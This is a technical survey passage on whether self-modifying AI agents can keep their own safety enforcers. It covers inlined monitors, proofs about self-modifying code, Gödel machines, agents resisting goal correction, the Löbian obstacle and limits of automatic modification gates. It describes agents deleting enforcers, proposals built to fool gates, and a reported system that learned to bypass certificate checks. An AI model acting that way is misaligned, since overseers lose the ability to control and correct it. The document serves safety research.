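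### Checks placed inside the program

Anderson's monitor is separate from the programs it controls. Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, point out two drawbacks of this separation. Switching between the program and the monitor takes time at every relevant event. The monitor also observes only events that cause a switch, such as calls to the operating system, while many rules concern events entirely inside an application.

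They therefore put the checks into the program itself, an arrangement known as an inlined reference monitor. A tool called the rewriter changes the program before it runs, in four steps:

1. It inserts a copy of the rule's automaton before every instruction.
2. It works out which of the automaton's conditions the next instruction already settles. An addition, for example, is neither a file read nor a message.
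3. It deletes the transitions that cannot occur at that point.
4. It translates what remains into machine code.

To enforce "no `Send` after a `FileRead`", the code inserted before each file read records the read. The code inserted before each send checks this record and halts the program if a file has been read. No inserted code remains before most other instructions.

The enforcer's code and memory now lie inside the program they are meant to constrain. Erlingsson and Schneider therefore say the program must be unable to jump around the checks or modify the variables that hold the automaton's state or appear in its conditions. It must also be unable to change its own code or cause other code to run, because new code could undo the other two protections.

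In Erlingsson and Schneider's prototype for Intel x86 processors, the rewriter protects its checks by adding a further rule that the program may write only to its own data and jump only to legitimate destinations. They argue by contradiction that this is enough. If any instruction subverted the checks, there would be a first one to do so. The rewriter put a check immediately before that instruction, and because no earlier instruction had subverted the checks, this one would have run as intended and stopped the instruction. The argument relies on the program's compiler to identify the legitimate destinations and never produce self-modifying code.

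The Java prototype relies on the language's type system. The names and types of the added variables prevent the program from referring to them. The program also cannot jump into the added code, because jumps can only go to labelled instructions and the added code contains no labels. But the rule must also forbid two ordinary features of Java: loading new classes during a run, and reflection, which lets a program inspect and use its own components. Vanoverberghe and Piessens say in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language* that it is non-trivial to ensure that an inlined monitor intercepts every relevant event in a modern language of this kind.

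The slowdown from the checks varied. With only the self-protection rule in force, three test programs on x86 took about 1.4, 1.7 and 3.6 times as long as the originals. In Java, an inlined version of the standard security checks was as fast as the built-in one. Erlingsson and Schneider (2000), in *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection*, later built two inlined monitors for another of Java's access rules and found that one performed competitively. They nevertheless judged that neither of the 1999 prototypes could become a practical tool. One reason was the difficulty of labelling events. Machine code for x86 has no explicit function calls, so anyone writing a rule had to recognise them from characteristic sequences of instructions.

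An inlined monitor is thus safe only in a program that cannot change its own code while running. A self-modifying agent can still use one if it writes a new version of its code, a rewriter outside its write perimeter inserts the checks, and the agent restarts from the result. The guarantee then depends on the rewriter and the parts around it, which came to roughly 5,000 lines in the x86 prototype. The agent also cannot generate a tool and install it without stopping, as in the plugin designs that Wei and colleagues describe, unless the tool goes through the rewriter first.

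### Proofs about code that rewrites itself

Hoare logic, the usual method of proving programs correct, has the same limitation. Each piece of code has a precondition and a postcondition. If the precondition is true when the code starts, the postcondition is true when it finishes. The method normally relies on the code staying the same.

A logic for self-modifying code drops the assumption that code is fixed. It treats instructions as data in memory, so preconditions and postconditions can describe them. Suppose a variable r starts at 0 and memory address 100 holds the instruction "add 1 to r". Before the program reaches that address, it replaces the instruction with "add 2 to r". If we assumed the code was fixed, we would wrongly conclude that r ends at 1. In the extended logic, the postcondition of the replacement step is that address 100 holds "add 2 to r", and we can use that fact in the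 next step to prove that r ends at 2. Computer scientists have proved such a logic sound using the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and have applied the logic to programs that run on ordinary processors.

These proofs remain manageable because of the frame rule, which comes from a branch of Hoare logic called separation logic. Write {P} C {Q} for the claim that code C leads from precondition P to postcondition Q, and P ∗ R for the claim that P and R hold in separate regions of memory. The frame rule is:

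from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

Code proved to stay within one region leaves every separate region unchanged. Let C be the agent's code, including any changes it makes to itself, and let R be "the enforcer's code and memory are intact". The rule then guarantees that the enforcer stays intact, but only given a proof that C stays within its own region. Nobody can supply that proof for code the agent has yet to write, so hardware memory protection or operating-system permissions have to provide the separation instead.

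Proving more than this, such as that the agent itself keeps rule A, requires an assumption about the future code. Every piece of code that the program may write and then run needs its own conditions and proof before the program starts. A template can cover many pieces, such as "add n to r" for any number n, but it must also exist in advance. This works for a loader that copies a known operating system into memory, or for an agent that switches among three approved test configurations. It does not work for an agent that uses a language model to write a new test runner, because the code to be proved doesn't exist until the model writes it.

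Sometimes a proof about a code generator can replace separate proofs about each piece of code it writes. Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, verified a compiler that translates a program into machine code at run time. The machine code depends on the program the compiler receives, so nobody could list every possible output beforehand. The proof covers every output because the compiler is fixed and follows known rules. Nobody can give a comparable proof for a language model, for example that every test runner it might write would report every failing test.

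Myreen's proof also had to model the processor's instruction cache. A processor keeps copies of recent instructions, so it may continue to run old code after the program has overwritten that code in memory. Agents have the same problem on a larger scale, because a process that loaded a file before an edit can keep running the old version. Inspecting the enforcer's files is therefore not enough to establish which version is running.

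Such proofs are still at an early stage for machine code that rewrites parts of individual instructions. *Smocq Formal Verification of Self Modifying Code* (2026) presents what it describes as the first way to prove arbitrary properties of real code of this kind in a proof assistant with a small trusted core. It gives a detailed proof for a toy program but only sketches one for a realistic hot patcher, which updates other software while that software runs.

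## Can a safety rule inside the agent's own code protect itself?

An enforcer works only while its code and memory stay intact, so the obvious remedy is to add a rule, rule D, that forbids the agent from changing the enforcement code.

Rule D is a safety property. If the labelling software records a `write_enforcer` event whenever the agent changes the enforcement code, any trace that breaks the rule contains this event, and restoring the old file does not undo the violation. The security automaton for rule D needs only one state, with a transition for every event except `write_enforcer`.

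An enforcer can apply rule D to its own code. If every write goes through the check, the enforcer blocks the first write that would alter it and so stays intact, as in Erlingsson and Schneider's argument for inlined monitors. The enforcement code can then be placed inside the agent's program.

But a coding agent can write to a file in many ways, such as through its editing tool, a shell command, a script it saved earlier, or a second agent. If any of these routes bypasses the enforcer, the agent can use it to overwrite the enforcer despite rule D. Adding a second enforcer to guard the first leaves the second one's code with the same problem. The chain of enforcers has to end in something the agent cannot change by any route, such as a file permission that the operating system applies to every process the agent can start. The enforcement code is then outside the write perimeter, so rule D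 adds no protection.

The wording of rule D also leaves gaps. An agent could reorganise its harness so that nothing calls the enforcer, without changing the enforcement code. The rule therefore has to cover the code that calls the enforcer, the setting that determines which enforcer the harness loads, and the enforcer's stored state. Each addition is one more thing the agent can't improve. Even the narrow version stops the agent from repairing a fault in the enforcer, and an exception for approved repairs requires a modification gate to approve them.

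### A program that can rewrite every part of itself

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, preprint, July 2026) gives a formal argument that no rule in an agent's source code is safe from the agent. It models the agent as a program that works on its own source code. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. For any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its transformed version.

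The program consists of a body and an encoded description of that body, from which it can reconstruct its whole source. The body contains a kernel, which runs the main loop, a block of settings, and a payload, which can hold anything. The settings specify an evaluator, a modifier, a time limit and the point where execution starts. Each round has four steps:

1. The kernel reconstructs the program's source.
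2. A simulator runs that source for a limited number of steps and records what happens.
3. The evaluator turns the record into a verdict, such as a score or a decision to accept or reject.
4. The modifier uses the verdict and the source to write a new source, which runs in the next round.

Zhang and colleagues call a sequence of rewrites viable if every program in it, except perhaps the last, still has this form. In Theorem A1, they state that any source code can be reached from the original program by a finite viable sequence, and that each part of the body changes in at least one viable sequence.

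The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that replaces the payload with the next string in a list of all possible strings, shortest first. After finitely many rounds, the payload contains the target source code as plain data. One more round, with a modifier that outputs the target regardless of its input, completes the sequence.

Replacing the kernel takes more care, because the program could crash if it overwrote code that was still running. The program first copies a new kernel into the payload, then changes the starting point in its settings so that the next round runs the new kernel. Finally, it overwrites the old one. If the old kernel contained the enforcer for rule A, the new kernel could be a copy without it, and the program would keep working throughout.

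Corollary A1 applies this to safety rules and shows that some viable sequence rewrites the rule, wherever it is in the source. The evaluator could veto such rewrites, but its own code is also part of the source, so another rewrite can remove the veto. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rule is unconditionally safe only if something outside the program enforces it, in a place the program cannot write to.

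### What the theorem leaves open

A given agent won't necessarily follow a sequence that removes the rule, even though one exists. Zhang and colleagues define a program's next version as the result of the evaluator and modifier stored in it, so each program has only one sequence of successors. But in their proof, they choose an evaluator and a modifier to suit the target.

A program whose modifier always returns the source unchanged has the required form but never becomes any other program, so Theorem A1, read literally, is false for it. The proof supports the weaker claim that for any target program, some choice of evaluator and modifier leads to it. The program's format therefore doesn't rule out any target, but its stored modifier may.

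A modifier that edits only the payload is a more useful example. If the enforcer is in the kernel, every later version has the same enforcer and the same modifier, so the rule survives indefinitely. Here rule D works from inside the source code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this point when they note that a stricter evaluator limits which sequences the program actually takes, but not which source codes are reachable in principle.

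This is of little help to the operator of an agent built on a language model. The model itself writes the modifications, its output depends on whatever it has read, and nobody can prove that it will never write a version without the enforcer. The weaker claim is therefore enough reason to put the enforcer where the agent cannot modify it.

Zhang and colleagues also call human oversight a structural necessity for any system that approaches full self-modification. Their corollary doesn't establish this, because the boundary it requires can be hardware or an external runtime. They don't claim that current agents fit the model, and they find no evidence that today's language models have the complete access to themselves that it assumes.

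### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

An agent that can remove a rule may still have a reason to keep it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite almost any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which scores how well things go.

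The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof of the following inequality:

expected utility if the machine makes this rewrite now > expected utility if it continues as it is

If the machine finds a proof in time, it carries out the rewrite. The proof has to show that making this rewrite now is better than continuing as it is, which includes searching for other rewrites. Schmidhuber therefore calls each such rewrite globally optimal (Theorem 4.1). The theorem assumes that the utility function can be expressed formally and that the axioms are consistent. For the result to apply to a real machine, the axioms also have to be true, because consistent axioms can still describe the hardware incorrectly.

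Zhang and colleagues prove that their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine if its evaluator accepts only rewrites with proofs of this kind. The Gödel machine's axioms are in the part it can rewrite, so its format does not protect them. The machine keeps them only as long as it cannot prove that changing them would be better.

The same is true of any safeguard. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may change its utility function if the change is provably better according to the old one. It may also delete its proof searcher, for example if repeating one simple action as fast as possible brings the greatest reward.

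Suppose the machine's utility function subtracts 50 for each untested deployment and 10 for the computing time needed to run rule A's enforcer for the rest of the machine's life. If nothing else affects utility, removing the enforcer is worthwhile when the expected number of untested deployments without it is below 0.2, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. The machine would therefore remove the enforcer even if this created a one-in-ten chance of a single untested deployment, which rule A forbids. If the utility function had no penalty for untested deployments, any saving in computing time would justify removing the enforcer.

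Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version, in which the machine only has to prove that a rewrite will not make things worse. It could then remove an enforcer that uses no computing resources, if it could prove that the enforcer would never be needed.

The proof requirement also forces the machine to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove worthwhile, including those whose proofs are too long to find with limited time and memory. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it could never prove that any rewrite was worthwhile. The machine would then keep its enforcer only because it never changed.

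### When an agent preserves its goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, ask when an agent has a reason to leave its own goals alone. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and also the policy or utility function that it will have at the next step. They compare three ways in which it could value its options:

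- A *hedonistic* agent values each future situation with the utility function that it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing its actions.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose it now earns an average of 0.5 per move, but would earn only 0.1 if it stopped caring about the game. Suppose also that each move counts for 90 percent as much as the one before it, so a constant reward of r per move is worth r / (1 − 0.9) = 10r in total. The table shows how each agent would value the moves that follow its decision.

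| Agent | Keeps its utility function | Replaces it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove the result in each row for the general case. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant utility function is always optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal under its original utility function.

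The proof of this last result is by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal and is considering a successor that would act worse in some situation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the worse behavior makes the successor's expected value lower than that of keeping the current policy. An optimal policy would therefore not choose this successor. Any successor it does choose is also optimal, so the same argument applies to the next change.

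Everitt and colleagues' result is stronger than an earlier one by Hibbard. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent changes itself only if the change strictly increases its expected value, so it never changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way, and show that its changes are still harmless as judged by its original utility function.

Their result depends on several assumptions:

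- The agent's initial policy is exactly optimal.
- The agent knows what each modification would do to it.
- Neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the environment depend on the modifications themselves.

Under the third assumption, the agent's utility function can penalise untested deployments but not the removal of the enforcer that prevents them. Under the theorem, the agent therefore preserves its goal, but it keeps the enforcer only if removing the enforcer would work against that goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that a designer could instead penalise all self-modification, but this would also discourage useful changes such as faster code.

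The theorem also covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. It doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs, for example by altering the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

Goal preservation can also work against the operator. If the original utility function contains a mistake, the agent has the same reason to preserve the mistake, and Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to resist correction. They also warn that the agent may stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility. An operator who relies on goal preservation to protect rule A therefore needs to specify the goal correctly at the start.

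### The Löbian obstacle

A careful agent might want a proof that its successor is trustworthy before handing over control. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, and ran into a problem they named the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, also using T. To approve the successor without checking each of its future actions, the agent has to prove statements of the form "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".

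This seems a modest thing to ask of a system that the agent already relies on. But Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T already proves X. This holds for any system that can express basic arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. The argument goes as follows:

1. Assume that T proves "if T proves X, then X".
2. Construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then X". Gödel's methods make this kind of self-reference possible.
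3. Now reason inside T. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because it can check its own proofs. Together, these give a proof of X. By the assumption in step 1, X is then true.
4. Step 3 has established "if T proves L, then X", which is L itself. So T proves L.
5. T can check this proof, so it also proves "T proves L". Combined with L, this gives X.

The agent can therefore vouch in advance only for actions it could already prove safe itself. This defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find proofs the agent has not found. If the agent vouched for every proof in T, including any proof that 0 = 1, T would prove that 0 = 1 and be worthless.

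The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T1 be T0 with the added assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, and build T2 from T1 and T3 from T2 in the same way. An agent that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2, which can approve one that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T0, and the chain ends there. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result as showing that an agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own. An agent meant to improve itself would lose some reasoning ability with every generation.

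The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber argues that the proof for one rewrite covers all the later rewrites that it affects. Theorem 4.1 still holds whenever the machine has such a proof. But if the rewrite installs a new proof searcher, the proof seems to require trusting theorems that the new searcher has not yet found, so the machine may be unable to produce it.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the problem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch first results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents a logic in which Löb's theorem cannot be derived. It describes agents that trust particular beliefs when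 they have good evidence for them, without assuming that all their beliefs are true. But removing the theorem does not by itself give such an agent grounds to trust a successor.

Real agents can search only for proofs of limited length, and the effect of this limit is still unclear. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of X has to be than the proof of "if T proves X, then X".

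Preserving an enforcer requires much less than trusting a successor's reasoning. The agent can confirm that a successor has the same three-state machine for rule A, and that its harness checks the machine before every action, just by examining existing code. This is not enough if the successor can rewrite that code, because the agent then has to predict the successor's decisions. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* suggests assuming a "fixed meta level" that the system never rewrites, which might make desirable properties easier to prove. This would mean keeping the enforcer outside the write perimeter.

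### Evidence that a rule will last

An operator may claim that an agent cannot remove a rule, or that it will choose not to. These claims need different evidence.

To show that the agent cannot remove the rule, the operator has to list every process the agent can start and every credential it can use, and show that none of them lets the agent write to the enforcer or bypass it. If the agent attempts a write and it fails, that supports the claim for that route. This evidence doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so retraining the agent doesn't invalidate it, but a new tool or permission can.

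If the operator relies on the agent choosing to keep the rule, the operator needs evidence about how the agent evaluates changes to itself. A Gödel machine would need true axioms and a utility function that makes the rule worth keeping. For the agents in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, the operator would have to show that the agent is realistic, starts with an optimal policy and has the right goal. Nobody can establish these facts by inspecting a language model, so the operator has to rely largely on tests of its behaviour. These tests should include cases where removing the enforcer would help the agent with its task, since otherwise the agent may leave the enforcer alone only because it has nothing to gain from removing it.

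An agent's record of keeping its enforcer is weak evidence that it will keep it over many more updates. Suppose an agent has left its enforcer in place through 1,000 updates, and each update carries the same independent chance of removing it. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on that chance is about 0.3 percent per update. At that rate, the chance of losing the enforcer within the next 1,000 updates would be 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95 percent. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful, because each update may change how the agent judges the next one.

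An agent can also lose a safeguard without any decision to remove it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on the Hyperagents system, whose programs rewrite their own improvement procedure. The experimenters included poisoned tasks with self-signed security certificates, which ordinary checks reject. The system added a standing instruction to bypass certificate checks, which helped with those tasks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks. Further rounds of improvement on clean tasks neither removed the instruction nor stopped the insecure code.

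Evidence about an agent's choices therefore has to cover its successors and any changes to how it improves itself. Pu and colleagues find that studies of systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure focus on gains in ability and less often test whether the system still keeps its constraints.

If an agent tries to overwrite its enforcer and fails, the operator learns that the boundary protecting the enforcer held on that route, but also that the agent will not reliably leave the enforcer alone. If the agent never tries, its record doesn't test the boundary, so the operator has to arrange for someone else to attempt the writes.

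## Can an automatic gate decide which self-modifications are safe?

An operator who wants an agent to improve its own enforcer, test runner or tools needs a modification gate. The agent may propose thousands of changes, so the operator would like the gate to be a program.

### One run or every run

The monitor for rule A only has to look up each event in its table, but a gate that must reject every change leading to an untested deployment has to predict, before the changed program runs, everything it could do.

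Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out an automatic gate that correctly judges the safety of every self-modification. The theorem concerns what programs do, not how their text is written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no program can correctly determine in every case which ones have it.

The halting problem implies that no gate can always tell whether an agent would ever break rule A by deploying untested code. For any program X, we can write an agent that runs X in isolation and then deploys untested code. This agent breaks rule A exactly when X finishes. A gate that was always right about rule A could therefore be used to determine whether X finishes, which no program can do for every X.

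The enforcer for rule A doesn't need an answer to this question, because it only has to refuse the deployment if X finishes. If X never finishes, there is no deployment to refuse.

A gate can still check a program's text, for example to confirm that a change leaves the enforcer's file unaltered. If an enforcer outside the write perimeter already blocks untested deployments, the gate doesn't have to predict them. It only has to protect what the enforcer depends on, such as complete mediation and accurate event labelling. But some of these conditions also concern behaviour. Rice's theorem applies to questions such as whether a new test runner would report every failing test.

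### A change that is good only if the gate rejects it

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study gates that have to recognise improvements. They call a gate sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it never rejects an improvement. They prove that no program that always reaches a verdict can be both.

Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Suppose the current agent scores 0. The proposed replacement works as follows:

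1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace the current agent with itself.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

Such a program exists by Kleene's recursion theorem. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects the replacement, the replacement scores 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

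The same argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. It also works for rule A, using a replacement that deploys untested code if the gate accepts the replacement and never deploys if the gate rejects it.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit example of a program that defeats the gate by predicting its verdict. The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that real agents propose such changes or that useful gates are impossible.

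An easier task might be to find one improvement among many proposals, without judging each one. Moser and colleagues show that this is also impossible in general. Suppose the first proposal is a program that outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 otherwise, and every later proposal is a copy of the current agent. If the search selects the first proposal, that program scores 0 and is not an improvement. If it selects a copy, it has not found an improvement either. If it selects nothing, it has missed an improvement, because the first proposal then scores 1.

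Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time on any proposal. If it always finishes, another program can try every possible sequence of coin flips and calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts. If that program accepts whenever the probability is at least one half, it is a perfect gate that uses no randomness, which the first result rules out.

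Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for the agent to construct the bad proposal, but the proposal still exists. The agent may also learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorems cover only automatic procedures, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person, but this doesn't show that the person would judge correctly.

### What a time limit restores

The impossibility no longer applies if the gate only has to check what a program does within a fixed number of steps. Moser and colleagues describe a search that examines a limited number of proposals, runs each for at most T steps, and selects the first that scores higher than the current agent within that limit. If generating each proposal is also time-limited, the search always finishes, and it finds an improvement in the time-limited score whenever the proposals contain one.

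Here, the self-referential proposal would have to run the whole search, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

However, a higher score within the limit can hide a lower score without it. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that a gate would accept one after another although each makes the agent worse. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved after the limit | Not solved | Solved in total |
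|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast and loses another. The gate counts only fast solutions, so the measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. In general, with 2k tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. None of these programs refers to itself or is designed to deceive the gate.

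Moser and colleagues recommend re-evaluating the agent from time to time with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss. It is still an open question how quickly the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of these checks.

Testing against a safety rule has the same limitation. If a gate runs a new version of the coding agent for 1,000 events, it can catch a deployment of untested code during those events, but a version that first deploys untested code at event 1,001 would pass.

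### A sound gate rejects good changes

These theorems rule out only gates that are both sound and complete. A gate that rejects every change is sound and keeps an already safe agent safe, but only trivially, like an enforcer that blocks every action. The practical question is how many good changes a sound gate has to reject.

In the general case, a gate that never accepts a program that could break rule A must wrongly reject infinitely many safe programs. Suppose it wrongly rejected only finitely many. We could then list those programs as exceptions and get a perfect gate, which Rice's theorem rules out.

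Moser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about gates that require a proof of improvement, such as the one in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A program could list every improvement provable in a given formal system by generating all the proofs, but no program could list every true improvement, because showing that the current agent scores 0 can require showing that it never finishes. A gate that requires proof therefore misses infinitely many improvements.

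But infinitely many rejections can still leave infinitely many acceptances, so this doesn't tell an operator how much improvement to expect.

### A fixed budget for mistakes

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, tries to calculate this for changes to an agent's weights. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens asks for two things:

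- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, which leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change.
- The sum of all the tₙ is infinite, so the gate doesn't in effect stop accepting good changes.

Scrivens considers classifiers that reduce each change to a few measured features and decide from those. Safe and unsafe changes overlap, so any set of feature values that some safe changes have also occurs among unsafe ones. For such a classifier,

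tₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where C is a constant that depends on the overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. Reducing the risk therefore also reduces the share of good changes that the classifier can accept.

For example, suppose the feature values of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the permitted risk is δₙ = 1/n², we can take β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.72. Then tₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3), and these bounds add up to about 9.8 over all n. Even if every proposal were safe and the agent ran for ever, the classifier would accept fewer than ten of them on average.

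This result covers risks that fall at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. If the risk falls more slowly but still has a finite total, as with 1/(n ln² n), the best classifier may be able to meet both conditions. Scrivens therefore also calculates a limit for a fixed number of proposals.

This example uses a million proposals, a total risk budget of 1, and the same two bell curves. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

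1. The best policy divides the budget equally, so δ is one in a million for each proposal.
2. Φ⁻¹(0.000001) ≈ −4.753, so the threshold for acceptance lies 4.753 standard deviations from the centre of the unsafe curve.
3. The centre of the safe curve is one standard deviation closer, which leaves 3.753.
4. Φ(−3.753) ≈ 0.0000872, so the classifier accepts about one safe change in 11,500.
5. Over a million proposals, this gives N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/N) + 1) ≈ 87 accepted changes.

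The total rises slowly with the number of proposals:

| Proposals | Good changes accepted, at most | Share of good changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 18.3 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 0.33% |
| 100,000 | 54.8 | 0.055% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 0.0087% |

These totals assume that every proposal is good. If only half of the million proposals are good, the classifier accepts about 44 good changes. It also accepts an average of 0.5 unsafe changes, so if its errors are independent, it has about a 39 percent chance of accepting at least one.

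The result depends heavily on how well the features separate safe changes from unsafe ones. With their centres three standard deviations apart, the same formula gives about 40,000 accepted changes, and with five it gives about 600,000. But Scrivens reports measured separations of 0.059 to 0.091 in three systems, for which the formula gives fewer than two accepted changes.

### Accepting only changes close to a safe version

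Scrivens contrasts the classifier with a verifier that accepts only changes it can prove safe. The verifier starts from a version of the system already known to be safe by some margin m, such as a robot controller that always stays at least m away from obstacles. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the behaviour can change per unit change in the weights. It accepts any new version whose weights are less than m/L from the original weights, because the behaviour then changes by less than L × m/L = m.

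If m and L are correct, this gate never accepts an unsafe change, at least in the situations for which the operator established the margin. Scrivens estimates that it would accept about 500,000 of the million proposals.

This figure assumes that the verifier accepts half of all good changes at every step. In Scrivens's tests, the rates were 35.2 percent for a language model and 28.6 percent for a small controller with 240 weights, which would lower the figure to 352,000 and 286,000. The figure also assumes that the agent keeps proposing versions close to one that is already known to be safe. The verifier could accept infinitely many such versions without the agent ever moving further than m/L from where it started. Before the agent can go further, somebody has to establish the safety margin of a new starting version.

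The verifier in this comparison also has more information, because it reads every weight while the classifier has only a few features. A classifier that could read every weight could apply the verifier's distance test itself. The gap between 87 and 500,000 therefore shows the value of better information and a proven margin, rather than a limit of 87 on every classifier.

Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The changes affected 147,456 weights in small matrices added to the model, a common way of adapting a model with little computation. A change counted as safe if it kept the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, below 32.6, twice the fine-tuned model's 16.3. All 50 changes inside the permitted distance were safe, and so were 92 of the 100 outside it.

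The test provides only limited support for the guarantee:

- Low perplexity doesn't show that an agent follows a safety rule. A model could predict text well and still deploy untested code.
- Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five. If the true value is larger, the proof fails. Scrivens reports bounds that don't depend on such estimates only for systems with up to 17,408 weights.
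- With a margin of 16.31 and L = 0.168, the formula permits a distance of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. The eight unsafe changes were all more than 3.8 away. If any of them was closer than 97, the estimate of L was too low.
- Fifty safe results out of 50 are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The theory also assumes that changes are continuous, which is nearly true of changes to weights. Scrivens notes that the results may not apply to discrete changes, which include most edits to prompts, tools and code.

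### Requiring a proof

For code, a proof is practical when the changed part is small. Suppose the coding agent proposes a faster version of the three-state machine for rule A. If the new version is also a finite-state machine, a program can run both on every possible event and record which pairs of states they can reach together. If each machine has three states, there are at most nine pairs to check. If the new machine refuses every event that the old one refuses in each of these pairs, this proves that the replacement is at least as strict.

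Such a gate would let the agent repair or speed up part of its own enforcer. It would be much less useful for a new test runner, because somebody would have to define what every test should report, and the agent would need a proof about arbitrary code. Nobody has such a proof for most changes to an agent built on a language model, so the gate would reject them.

### Requiring statistical evidence

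Many self-modifying agents use a weaker standard and keep any change that raises their score on a set of test problems. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) points out that an agent that does this hundreds of times with the same problems will accept many changes that scored higher only by chance.

ZayxShawn's gate treats each decision as a series of bets. It runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with 1 unit of money and, on each remaining problem, bets half its money on the new version. A win multiplies its money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the change if its money reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, but with one loss along the way it needs ten wins.

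If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the gate checks the total, so the gate can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

ZayxShawn tested the gate on small language models that edited their own prompts for solving maths problems. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. Agents that kept every change that raised their score accepted an average of three or more changes per run, and 30 to 42 percent of those changes did not help. Agents with the betting gate accepted only the real improvement. When the improvement was smaller, however, agents with the gate gained 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for those that kept every higher-scoring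 change.

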